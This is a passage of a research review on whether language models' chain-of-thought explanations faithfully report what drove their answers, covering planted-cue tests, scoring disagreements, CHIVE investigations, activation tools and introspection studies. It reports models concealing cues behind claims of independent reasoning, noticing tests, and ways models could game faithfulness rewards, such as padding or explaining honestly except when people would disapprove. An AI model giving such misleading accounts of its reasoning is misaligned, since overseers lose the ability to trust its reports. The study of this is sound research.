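The dispute over Haiku is partly about the level of description. Like Williams and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the right level depends on the explanation's purpose, since guaranteeing a model's behaviour requires more detail than crudely adjusting it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also lets the exact measure of faithfulness depend on the situation. But choosing a level doesn't make every statement at that level true. "I added the numbers" is true of Haiku, but the more detailed statement "I carried the 1" appears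 to be false.

People can agree on which combinations of the two cues lead to D and still disagree about whether either cue caused the choice, because "would alter the output" can be read in more than one way. An interventionist should adopt something like Halpern and Pearl's definition, since a criterion under which neither cue mattered, even though the model would have answered differently if both were removed, is no use for oversight.

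In the cases of the lookup table and the bank's manual, people who know everything about the model could still disagree about whether its explanation is faithful, because they use the word differently. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. By that definition, the lookup model's explanation is unfaithful and the bank model's is faithful, and successful predictions and interventions are evidence of faithfulness but don't guarantee it. Someone who only needs to know what a model will do next doesn't need that guarantee, but it would be clearer to call an explanation that lacks it predictive rather than faithful.

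## Whether current tests measure faithfulness

The lookup table and the bank's rule are easy to judge because we know how those imaginary models work. For real models, researchers have to rely on tests, and a test can give the wrong result even when everyone agrees on the criterion.

### Mentioning a cue and crediting it

The planted-cue test checks whether a model's reasoning acknowledges the cue. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as acknowledging it, and Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found that the choice of definition changes the results a lot.

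Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and five kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong answer. Twelve open-weight reasoning models, with 7 billion to a trillion parameters, switched to the answer in the cue 10,276 times between them. Young scored the reasoning from all these cases in three ways. A list of 38 keyword patterns found a reference to the cue in 74.4% of cases. When a panel of three language models also voted on the cases without a keyword, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the cue was a reason for the answer, said yes in 69.7%. (Young's breakdown of the keyword results by kind of cue implies about 82% instead of 74.4%, so the other two figures are safer to compare.)

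| Kind of cue | Acknowledged, keywords and panel | Acknowledged, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading information | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for opinions. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the keywords and panel found an acknowledgement and Claude didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. Typically, a model writes that the professor suggested B and then adds, "After careful analysis of the chemical properties, I also arrive at B." The model mentions the opinion but doesn't say that it influenced the answer.

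Young considers both ways of scoring defensible. But in all these cases the model had given a different answer without the cue, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. Claude's question is therefore closer to the interventionist criterion. The keyword method has the same weakness as the reward Qwen received for writing that its colleague's answer was correct.

Claude's verdicts can't be treated as ground truth either. Young had no human labels to check them against, and Claude seems lenient in counting a remark that option D best fitted "the expected format" as an acknowledgement of a cue in the metadata.

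The choice of method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the keywords and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Claude (68.3%). DeepSeek's R1 scored 94.8% with the keywords and panel and 74.8% with Claude. Anthropic reported 39% for R1, although it used different prompts and a different version of the model.

Automatic judges can be bad at applying a strict standard. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used gpt-oss-20b to look for explicit statements that a cue had influenced the answer, and checked it against 100 texts they labelled by hand. The judge agreed with their labels 80% of the time. Their figures imply that only 16 of the texts credited the cue, and that the judge found 5 of these and wrongly flagged 9 others. Marking every text as not crediting the cue would have matched their labels 84% of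 the time. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only one text, but it found just 4 of the 16.

### Is silence about a cue unfaithful?

Turpin's team, Anthropic and many others count reasoning as unfaithful if it omits a cue that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Because a model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, any readable account has to leave most of it out. An account that omits the cue may still be right about other factors that affected the answer.

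To support this, they took reasoning from models that had followed a cue without mentioning it, and applied other tests to it. One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. For Qwen 3 32B, on science questions where black squares marked the suggested answer, this changed 47 of 65 answers, so the reasoning had often mattered. For Llama 3.3 70B, when the metadata contained the suggested answer, it changed 1 of 471 answers.

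They also made three smaller models unlearn one step of their reasoning at a time, and counted the reasoning as faithful if losing any step changed the answer. Llama 3.2 3B passed in more than half the cases for every kind of cue and every set of questions. Gemma 3 4B did much worse, passing in none of the 83 cases on one set with the professor cue. The test covers only cases where the model gives the same answer without writing any reasoning. Passing it suggests that the model relied on the knowledge in a step, but not that it needed the written text.

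Another experiment asked whether models would mention the cue if they had more chances. The researchers sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the cue:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that followed the cue, and $c$ is the number of those that also mentioned it. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor cue, the average reached almost 90% with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign that explanations leave out the cue mostly because they are incomplete.

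This is their weakest argument, because the formula's value can never fall as $k$ grows. A model that mentioned the cue at random in 14% of its responses would also reach 91% with 16 responses. They reply that randomness would not explain why the curves for metadata and black squares stayed almost flat, but a random mention rate close to zero would also produce a flat curve. People also usually read one response, not 16.

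Their best evidence comes from swapping reasoning between prompts. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the cued answer when the model sees prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the cue and the reasoning that the model wrote in response to it. The cue then has two effects:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose a model answers a question without seeing the professor's opinion. It chooses B 20% of the time when given reasoning it wrote before seeing the opinion, and 50% of the time when given reasoning it wrote after seeing it. The indirect effect is then 30 percentage points. For the three smaller models, the professor cue had an indirect effect above zero on every set of questions, although the reasoning didn't mention the cue. But the metadata cue had a negative indirect effect for Qwen 3 32B, meaning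 the reasoning made the cued answer less likely.

So a model can omit a cue from reasoning that helped to produce its answer, but that doesn't mean the reasoning is faithful. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the cue led a model to interpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear. That misreading may well have produced the answer, but a reader wouldn't know why the model made it.

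Whether an omission is harmless depends on what the rest of the explanation leads a reader to expect. An explanation that leaves out the professor is misleading if it makes a reader wrongly expect the same answer without him, even if we call it merely incomplete. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that the cue test covers only one factor, so a model can fail it and still be right about everything else it says.

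### Testing the tests

Researchers can check a test by applying it to models whose reasons they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such models by giving two copies of the same model different false beliefs, mostly by stating the beliefs in the prompt. For example, one copy believes that Rihanna is a researcher and the other believes that she is a lawyer. Both say that she isn't a singer, but "she is a researcher" is the true explanation for only one of them. A good test $F$ should give the true explanation $e_i$ a higher score than the false one $e_i'$, so they measured how often this happened:

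$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F(e_i) > F(e_i')\big]$$

The table shows the results for factual questions like this one. These are the most reliable of their four sets of results, because here the false beliefs nearly always seemed to take hold. A test that gave random scores would get 50%.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 82.4% | 28.0% |
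| Cut the reasoning short | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Add a mistake to the reasoning | 49.3% | 40.5% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| CC-SHAP, applied to the reasoning | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Simulatability | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Insert a word into the question | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The very low figures in the last two rows are a little unfair to those tests. Each test can give only a few different scores, so the two explanations often tie, and the formula counts every tie as a failure. When the researchers used a yes-or-no version of the test with dots, its result for Qwen fell from 82.4% to 0.8%. The low figures therefore mean that these tests seldom distinguish two such explanations, not that they favour false ones.

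The top row is more worrying. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen but did worse than chance for Gemma. Paraphrasing was more dependable across the four sets of questions, but rarely much better than chance.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures of information flow in a different way. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B hard science questions with cues, kept the cases in which the cue changed the answer, and had four recent language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek. The measure of sufficiency and both gradient measures also favoured Qwen, but another measure of necessity ranked the two models the wrong way round. That measure compares the model's answers when it can and can't draw on its reasoning:

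$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\big)$$

Qwen's answers changed less without the reasoning, so it got the lower necessity score. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased. But the cue is still in the prompt when the reasoning is hidden, so a model whose reasoning discloses that it follows the professor can still take the professor's answer from the prompt and get a low score. Needing the reasoning is different from disclosing the use of a cue, so measures of the two may rank a pair of models differently.

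For the same reason, the success of the other measures isn't strong evidence for them. Two models provide only one comparison, which a measure would get right half the time by chance. Jia and colleagues have a better reason to prefer gradients. In a model trained to repair programs, a related measure of the prompt's direct influence varied erratically with how certain the model was of its answer, while the gradient measure changed much more smoothly.

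### When models stop following cues

As models get better at ignoring cues, the planted-cue test has fewer cases to score, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. They think tests based on finding errors in a model's reasoning will have the same problem when those errors become rarer. They also quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

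In one of Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, black squares led Llama 3.3 70B to switch to the suggested answer on only 6 of 500 science questions. It never mentioned the squares in those six cases, so its reasoning counts as 100% unfaithful on this test. With so few cases, though, the true rate of mentioning them could be as high as about 46%.

The remaining cases are also unlikely to be typical. A model that usually ignores cues will probably follow them mainly on questions it finds difficult, and it may explain itself differently on those. If a model ignores every cue, the test gives no result, even though influences that nobody planted may still affect the model's answers.

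In early 2026, open-weight models still followed cues often enough to be tested with them. In Young's experiment, these models switched to the cued answer on about a third of the prompts with cues, with rates from 22% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 53% for Qwen3.5-27B. Mayne and colleagues' own test doesn't depend on cues, but they occasionally saw signs that a model had detected it was being tested, which could distort the results of any of these methods.

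### Are larger models more faithful?

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger models in the same family were more faithful on every measure. Parcalabescu and Frank, who tested 11 models, could neither detect a relationship with size nor rule one out. In Matton and colleagues' test of three models, the oldest appeared most faithful, but the scores were too uncertain to confirm this. Mayne and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but they saw no clear trend among commercial models.

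Some of this conflict is only apparent. Siegel and colleagues tested open models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, and the smallest could barely follow the instructions. A trend across that range is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' view that size matters only up to a modest level of ability.

The studies also measured different things, so a larger model could easily do better on Siegel and colleagues' common-sense tasks and worse on Matton and colleagues' questions about social bias.

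The scoring method can change which model scores higher. In Young's data, Claude judged that OLMo-3.1-32B acknowledged cues more often than the smaller OLMo-3-7B, by 81.0% to 56.9%. With the keywords and panel, the smaller model was ahead, by 80.2% to 71.9%. The tests' accuracy may also depend on the model's size. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their checks on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, some tests got better with size on one task and worse on another. A score difference between small and large models may therefore come partly from the test. It is fairly safe to say that very small models explain themselves badly, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule beyond that.

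### What a training reward would inherit

A flaw that adds only some error to a measurement can do more harm in training, because training pushes the model to exploit it. A model trained on the usual cue test could get a perfect score by always saying that the cue influenced its answer, since the test has no penalty for saying so falsely. If the model learned to ignore cues instead, the trainers would have nothing left to reward. Zaman and Srivastava also warn that rewarding models for mentioning artificial cues may not teach them to reveal the influences that matter in real use.

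A reward based on a language model's judgement also reflects the judge's mistakes. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, 14 texts in the hand-labelled sample would have earned a reward, and 9 of them would not have deserved it. Training would then favour whatever wording the judge tends to accept.

Siegel and colleagues point out that tests that insert words use only adjectives and adverbs, so a model could learn to game the tests by filling its explanations with these and leaving out everything else. They also worry that a model rewarded for both faithfulness and human approval could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of the real reason.

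Training on tests that damage a model's written reasoning rewards the model for depending on that text, which isn't always desirable. If trainers add a mistake and reward a change of answer, they reward the model for being misled but not for noticing the mistake. The paraphrasing test instead rewards keeping the same answer when the wording changes. Ideally, a model would do well on both kinds of test, but training on one test doesn't reliably improve results on the others.

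Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models on one faithfulness test at a time to see whether their scores on other tests improved. They left out cue tests because the results depend so much on how one identifies an acknowledgement of the cue. Training on a test that alters the reasoning in one way improved the score on a test that alters it in another way in only 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions.

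Training on the unlearning test transferred more reliably, improving scores on the other kinds of test in 47 of 55 comparisons. But the effect on the unlearning score itself was small, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the science questions. The original version of this test also favours long explanations, because an explanation passes if any one of its steps matters. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring the share of steps that mattered. If trainers used the gradient measure of necessity as a reward, padding might also raise the score, because the measure adds up the influence of every word in the reasoning.

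Mayne and colleagues suggest NSG as a possible training reward. NSG is an average, so a model would lose very little reward if its explanations never mentioned a bias that affected 1 in 100 decisions.

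## What models learn when trained to explain themselves

Trainers can only score explanations of the cases in their training set, so the training is useful only if what the model learns applies to other cases. Earlier results give some reason to doubt that it does. Counterfactual Simulation Training, for example, worked well on planted cues but hardly helped with general counterfactuals.

It also matters whether a trained model's explanations draw on the internal state that produced its answer or on a learned description of its behaviour, like the manual that the bank's model repeats. If training produces only learned descriptions, a developer can defend the explanations as predictions of the model's behaviour but has little reason to treat them as reports on its computation.

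### Finding causes that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to get training data that doesn't depend on planted cues. It looks for surprising behaviour in a model's ordinary responses and runs experiments to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies `max` by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

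CHIVE investigates such a mistake in four steps.

1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations from a public collection called WildChat, and collect 30 responses to each (10 when making training data).
2. Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.
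3. Have the investigator guess at causes and test each guess by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and counting how often the behaviour recurs. It usually runs between 5 and 15 such experiments. When it renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.
4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and discard investigations with low scores.

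Renaming only one of the two parameters removed most of the errors, so the two names seem to mislead Gemma mainly in combination. With the names `upper` and `lower`, Gemma was wrong 57% of the time. It made the same mistake when it saw the function alone, so the rest of the script wasn't the cause. When a comment explained what the two parameters do, Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time.

"The parameter names misled me" would be a faithful explanation under the interventionist criterion, and it would help a reader predict what Gemma does with other names. It doesn't explain what happened inside the network to produce this effect. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that it does, because they use "explanation" only for claims about behaviour that can be tested by changing the prompt.

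CHIVE also finds misleading chains of thought. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought them worth testing. The labels come from running the model again, so they don't depend on whether the investigator understood the behaviour. The investigator's written explanations are less reliable, and Karvonen and colleagues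 expect many to be partly wrong or to omit important causes.

This data is fairly cheap. The 28,330 investigations of Qwen3-8B for training cost about $26,000, or less than a dollar each.

### Yes-or-no predictions and open-ended explanations

The same investigations can train a model in two ways. In the first, the model rereads one of its own responses and answers yes or no to a claim about what would change that response. In the second, it explains the response in its own words, and training teaches it to reproduce the investigator's report, which lists the causes, the supporting experiments and the guesses that failed.

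Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Opus. They also had the much larger Qwen3.5 397B investigate itself, to check that any improvement didn't depend on learning from a stronger model.

Training on yes-or-no predictions substantially improved both models' performance on new WildChat conversations and on transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that tests models in simulated scenarios. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without training on the task. When Karvonen and colleagues restored the claims they had filtered out, many of which had vague causes, the trained models did slightly better than Opus.

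The training also carried over to planted cues, which it hadn't targeted. In one test, the cue was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the other test used cues in multiple-choice questions. Karvonen and colleagues know of no earlier training of this kind that carried over to an entirely new setting. The table shows how often each model attributed its answer to the cue before and after training. A perfect model would score 100% in the columns where the cue mattered and 0% in the others.

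| Model and cue | Yes/no, cue mattered | Yes/no, cue didn't matter | Open-ended, cue mattered | Open-ended, cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% | 1% → 84% | 1% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% | 9% → 59% | 1% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 61% | 0% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, multiple choice | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% | 38% → 70% | 3% → 29% |

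In the yes-or-no test, the smaller model at first answered almost every time that the cue had affected its answer. After training, it could tell fairly well when a user's opinion had mattered. The larger model also improved, but it still missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. It ranked the cases by probability better than that miss rate suggests, so it may mostly have needed a lower threshold for saying yes.

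Some of the skill with multiple-choice cues may come from ordinary knowledge. The cues sometimes pointed to the right answer, and in those cases the model would often have given that answer anyway. A model could do better than chance by checking whether its answer was correct, without knowing the cue's effect.

Open-ended explanations gave much weaker results. Qwen3-8B learned to say, more than 80% of the time, that the user's opinion had influenced its answer, whether or not it had. A test that only counted mentions would have recorded an improvement from 1% to 84%, even though the model hadn't learned to tell when the opinion mattered. The larger model did learn to make this distinction, and its accuracy over both kinds of cue rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus.

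Karvonen and colleagues also gave the open-ended explanations to five simulators, which had to judge claims from new investigations. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, which already predicted well from the transcript alone. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, but these were often wrong.

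Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped simulators even without any training, but their models mostly made yes-or-no predictions from rows of a table. Saying that a patient's age mattered is probably much easier than noticing that two parameter names caused a mistake. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their tests may understate what the models learned, since an explanation can be correct without covering the particular edit a simulator has to judge. When they looked only at behaviours with a single clear trigger, the trained models named the trigger more often. But the same pipeline produced the training data and this test, so they treat the result as preliminary.

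The two kinds of training probably gave different results partly because a yes-or-no question already names a possible cause, while a model that writes an explanation has to find one. Cheah and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a similar problem with inserted words. The yes-or-no labels are also more accurate than the investigator's reports. The skill that transferred better is the less useful one, because anyone who can describe an edit and query the model can make the edit and see what happens.

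### Looking for the cause in the activations

Whatever made Gemma misread the function must have had some effect on its activations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether tools that read activations could help an observer judge the claims. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

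- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a description in ordinary prose.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

They scored the observer by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the three tools, in the order above. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. Qwen3-8B's activations were no more helpful than Gemma's.

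This is surprising, because the same kinds of tools have helped in "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such quirks are easier to find because the activations contain something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, so an observer who has read the prompt learns little from finding that the model represents the parameter names. The observer needs to know whether those names caused the mistake.

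The tools almost never identified causal links. Of 479 claims about Gemma where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal link for only 3. Probes have the same problem, because a model can encode something without using it.

The tools' descriptions could also be misleading. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, so the observer predicted that changing the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt would make no difference. But Gemma had copied "xqc" from that setting, and stopped using it when the investigator changed the setting. The observer had leaned slightly towards the right answer before it consulted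 the tool.

Supporters of these tools often say their real use is to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older versions of Opus to guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. The first three guesses included the cause the tool had found at least 60% of the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a capable model could often think of the same causes without the tool.

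The negative result has limits. The observer could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Better tools might find the causal links in the activations, or the links might be visible only in the model's weights. Nobody knows how well a perfect observer could do. Researchers also need these tools most for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model acted on an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. The result still counts against using such tools to label explanations for training, because a model trained on these labels might learn to say what it was representing but not why it acted.

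### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model might have access to causes that these tools can't find. In the standard test for this, researchers train model A to predict its own behaviour and train model B on the same data about A. They then ask both models new questions about A. If A relies only on what it learned from the data, a similarly capable B should do equally well. If A does better, it probably has privileged access to information about itself.

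The test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about properties of their hypothetical answers, such as the second letter of the word they would write after "Near the summits of Mount". For a model that would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning.

After training, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour on new tasks 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so its lower score is hard to attribute to a lack of ability. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More data made little difference, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

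In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised a description of itself, it should have continued to predict the old behaviour.

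They suggest that the models simulate themselves, first working out internally what they would write and then identifying its second letter. This would explain why the models did badly at predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. A model can't work out a whole review internally before giving a one-word reply.

Simulation is a limited kind of self-knowledge. Someone can predict whether a joke will make them laugh by thinking of the joke, without knowing what makes it funny. *Can LLMs Introspect?* by Singh and colleagues sets a stricter standard for introspection. The task must be impossible to solve from the input alone, and the model must also represent its own internal representations. Good performance alone can't establish that second condition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes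 that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of how they process information.

Simulation could still produce a good explanation under the interventionist criterion, because a model that simulates its answer with and without the professor's opinion can correctly report whether the opinion affected the answer. But Binder and colleagues found that Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own behavior on a question of this kind. They trained both models to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

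Karvonen and colleagues ran the same comparison with CHIVE's claims. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about each model, and neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-explanation, and concluded that general ability mattered at least as much as whether a model was explaining itself.

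*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, although their performance doesn't transfer easily between tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results mixed. It cites a study in which models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched their own output probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

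#### Swapping explanations between models

Mayne and colleagues tested privileged access without training any models. They replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then compared how much each helped the simulators. The model's own explanation helped more in all five model families, even when the outside model was stronger. NSG was higher by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and by up to 4.3 for GPT-5.

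They conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but there is a simpler explanation. The outside model was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same, and had learned nothing about the model it was standing in for. Suppose GPT-5 gives more weight to a patient's age than Claude does, and each model's explanation reflects this. GPT-5's explanation will then predict GPT-5's answers better than Claude's explanation will, but Claude might have written an equally good one after seeing a few thousand of GPT-5's answers.

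A reasoning model could also have an advantage because it has seen its own chain of thought. Gemma 3, the only family without one, had the smallest advantage, though it was still significant. The result shows that the explanations contain something specific to each model. But most of their value isn't model-specific, since explanations from outside models achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG that the models' own explanations did.

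#### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | What the outsider knew about the model | Advantage of the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict a property of a short answer | Same training data | 13 points (GPT-4o) and 17 points (Llama) |
| Binder and colleagues | Predict whether pressure would change an answer | Same training data | None |
| Li and colleagues | Predict Qwen's answer without a hint | Same training data | 25 points |
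| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit would change a behaviour in ordinary responses | Same training data | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain an answer to a simulator | Only that both gave the same answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |

Some of these differences could depend on whether a model can simulate its own response. It can probably work out a single letter internally, but in CHIVE it has to predict how often a behaviour would appear in responses of up to 500 tokens. It can't easily simulate 30 such responses, so it has to rely on a general sense of what affects its behaviour, which another model can also learn.

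This doesn't explain why one study found an advantage with hints and another didn't, since a model can simulate a short answer in either case. The results may differ because the study that found an advantage also required the model to name its new answer, which may have led it to work the answer out. Llama's tendency to follow hints on hard questions may be enough to predict only whether an answer will change.

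Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used the same two models. The effect may be fragile. Or a model may have to learn the general patterns in its behaviour before training can teach it to use any private information. Those patterns are quick to learn when every example involves a hint, but CHIVE's examples are so varied that the models may not have finished learning them.

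### Explanations that keep up with the model

The strongest evidence that training can connect explanations to a model's own state comes from Guo and colleagues, who compared a model with its earlier version. They trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed, using labels based on its answers before training. Suppose the model originally answered A with a hint and B without one. The label would be that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If training happens to make the model ignore the hint, it will answer B with or without the hint, and the label will be out of date.

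A model that had only learned to reproduce its labels would still say that its answer would change. The trained models more often described their current behaviour correctly, even though none of their labels in these cases did. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of people's Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Refusals are harder because the model has to predict a property of a full response.

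Coupling depended on a penalty for changes in behaviour, known as regularisation. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\mathcal{M}_0}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{M}}(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is low when the model $\mathcal{M}$ answers the question $q$ with the old explanation $e$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that is low when the model's answers stay close to those of the original model $\mathcal{M}_0$. With the penalty, the model's behaviour on the multiple-choice questions matched the original about 86% of the time during training. Without it, the match fell to about 54%, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Coupling appeared even with a small penalty, once $\lambda$ reached about 0.005.

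Explanations follow changes in behaviour only when a penalty keeps those changes small. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the labels have to remain mostly true of the model while it learns from them. This makes sense, because a model can get most labels right by consulting its own behaviour only if most of them are true of it.

They tested this by relabelling the examples at every step so that a chosen share of the labels were true of the current model and the rest were false. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were true. When 60% or less were true, the explanations became poor descriptions of both the old and the new behaviour.

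The 0.7 threshold isn't a general rule, however. In another experiment, the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B and agreed with the original Qwen's only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The relabelling experiment also used five times the usual learning rate, because wrong labels did little damage at the normal rate. When Guo and colleagues raised the learning rate in their standard setup, the model's behaviour drifted further from its labels but coupling became stronger, contrary to their hypothesis. They acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

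To check whether the model's behaviour had just become easier to explain, they trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on labels from the trained model. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, no better than the trained model explained the original. The trained model explained itself more accurately than the copy explained it. This resembles the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models, except that the copy is almost identical to the model it explains.

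Coupling also extended to new behaviour. Guo and colleagues invented nonsense questions, such as how to classify imaginary crystals, and trained the model on answers to them but not on explanations. The model then correctly explained how a hint affected its answers 90.5% of the time for these questions and 79.8% of the time for new nonsense questions. A model without this extra training could explain the new behaviour only at chance, and the bank's model would also have failed this test.

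#### Evidence from inside the model

To see whether the answers and the explanations share any internal computation, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. The question that asks for an explanation also contains the original prompt, so they could replace activations at the same place in both cases and compare the effects. They measured each effect as

$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}$$

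where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for an output, the source is the run that supplies the activations, and the target is the run that receives them. The result is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the output of the source run.

In the model trained with the penalty, patches that had a large effect on the answer also tended to have a large effect on the explanation. The correlation across places in the network was 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 for the original model. Some correlation is expected in all three models because the answer and the explanation depend on the same prompt, but the shared prompt can't account for the difference between the models.

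The training used only behavioural labels and didn't reward the model for using any particular internal state. But the model seems to have learned to base its explanations on some of the same activations as its answers. Training on a target from the interventionist criterion can therefore produce this kind of connection between explanations and answers, which the other criteria don't test for and the bank's model lacks.

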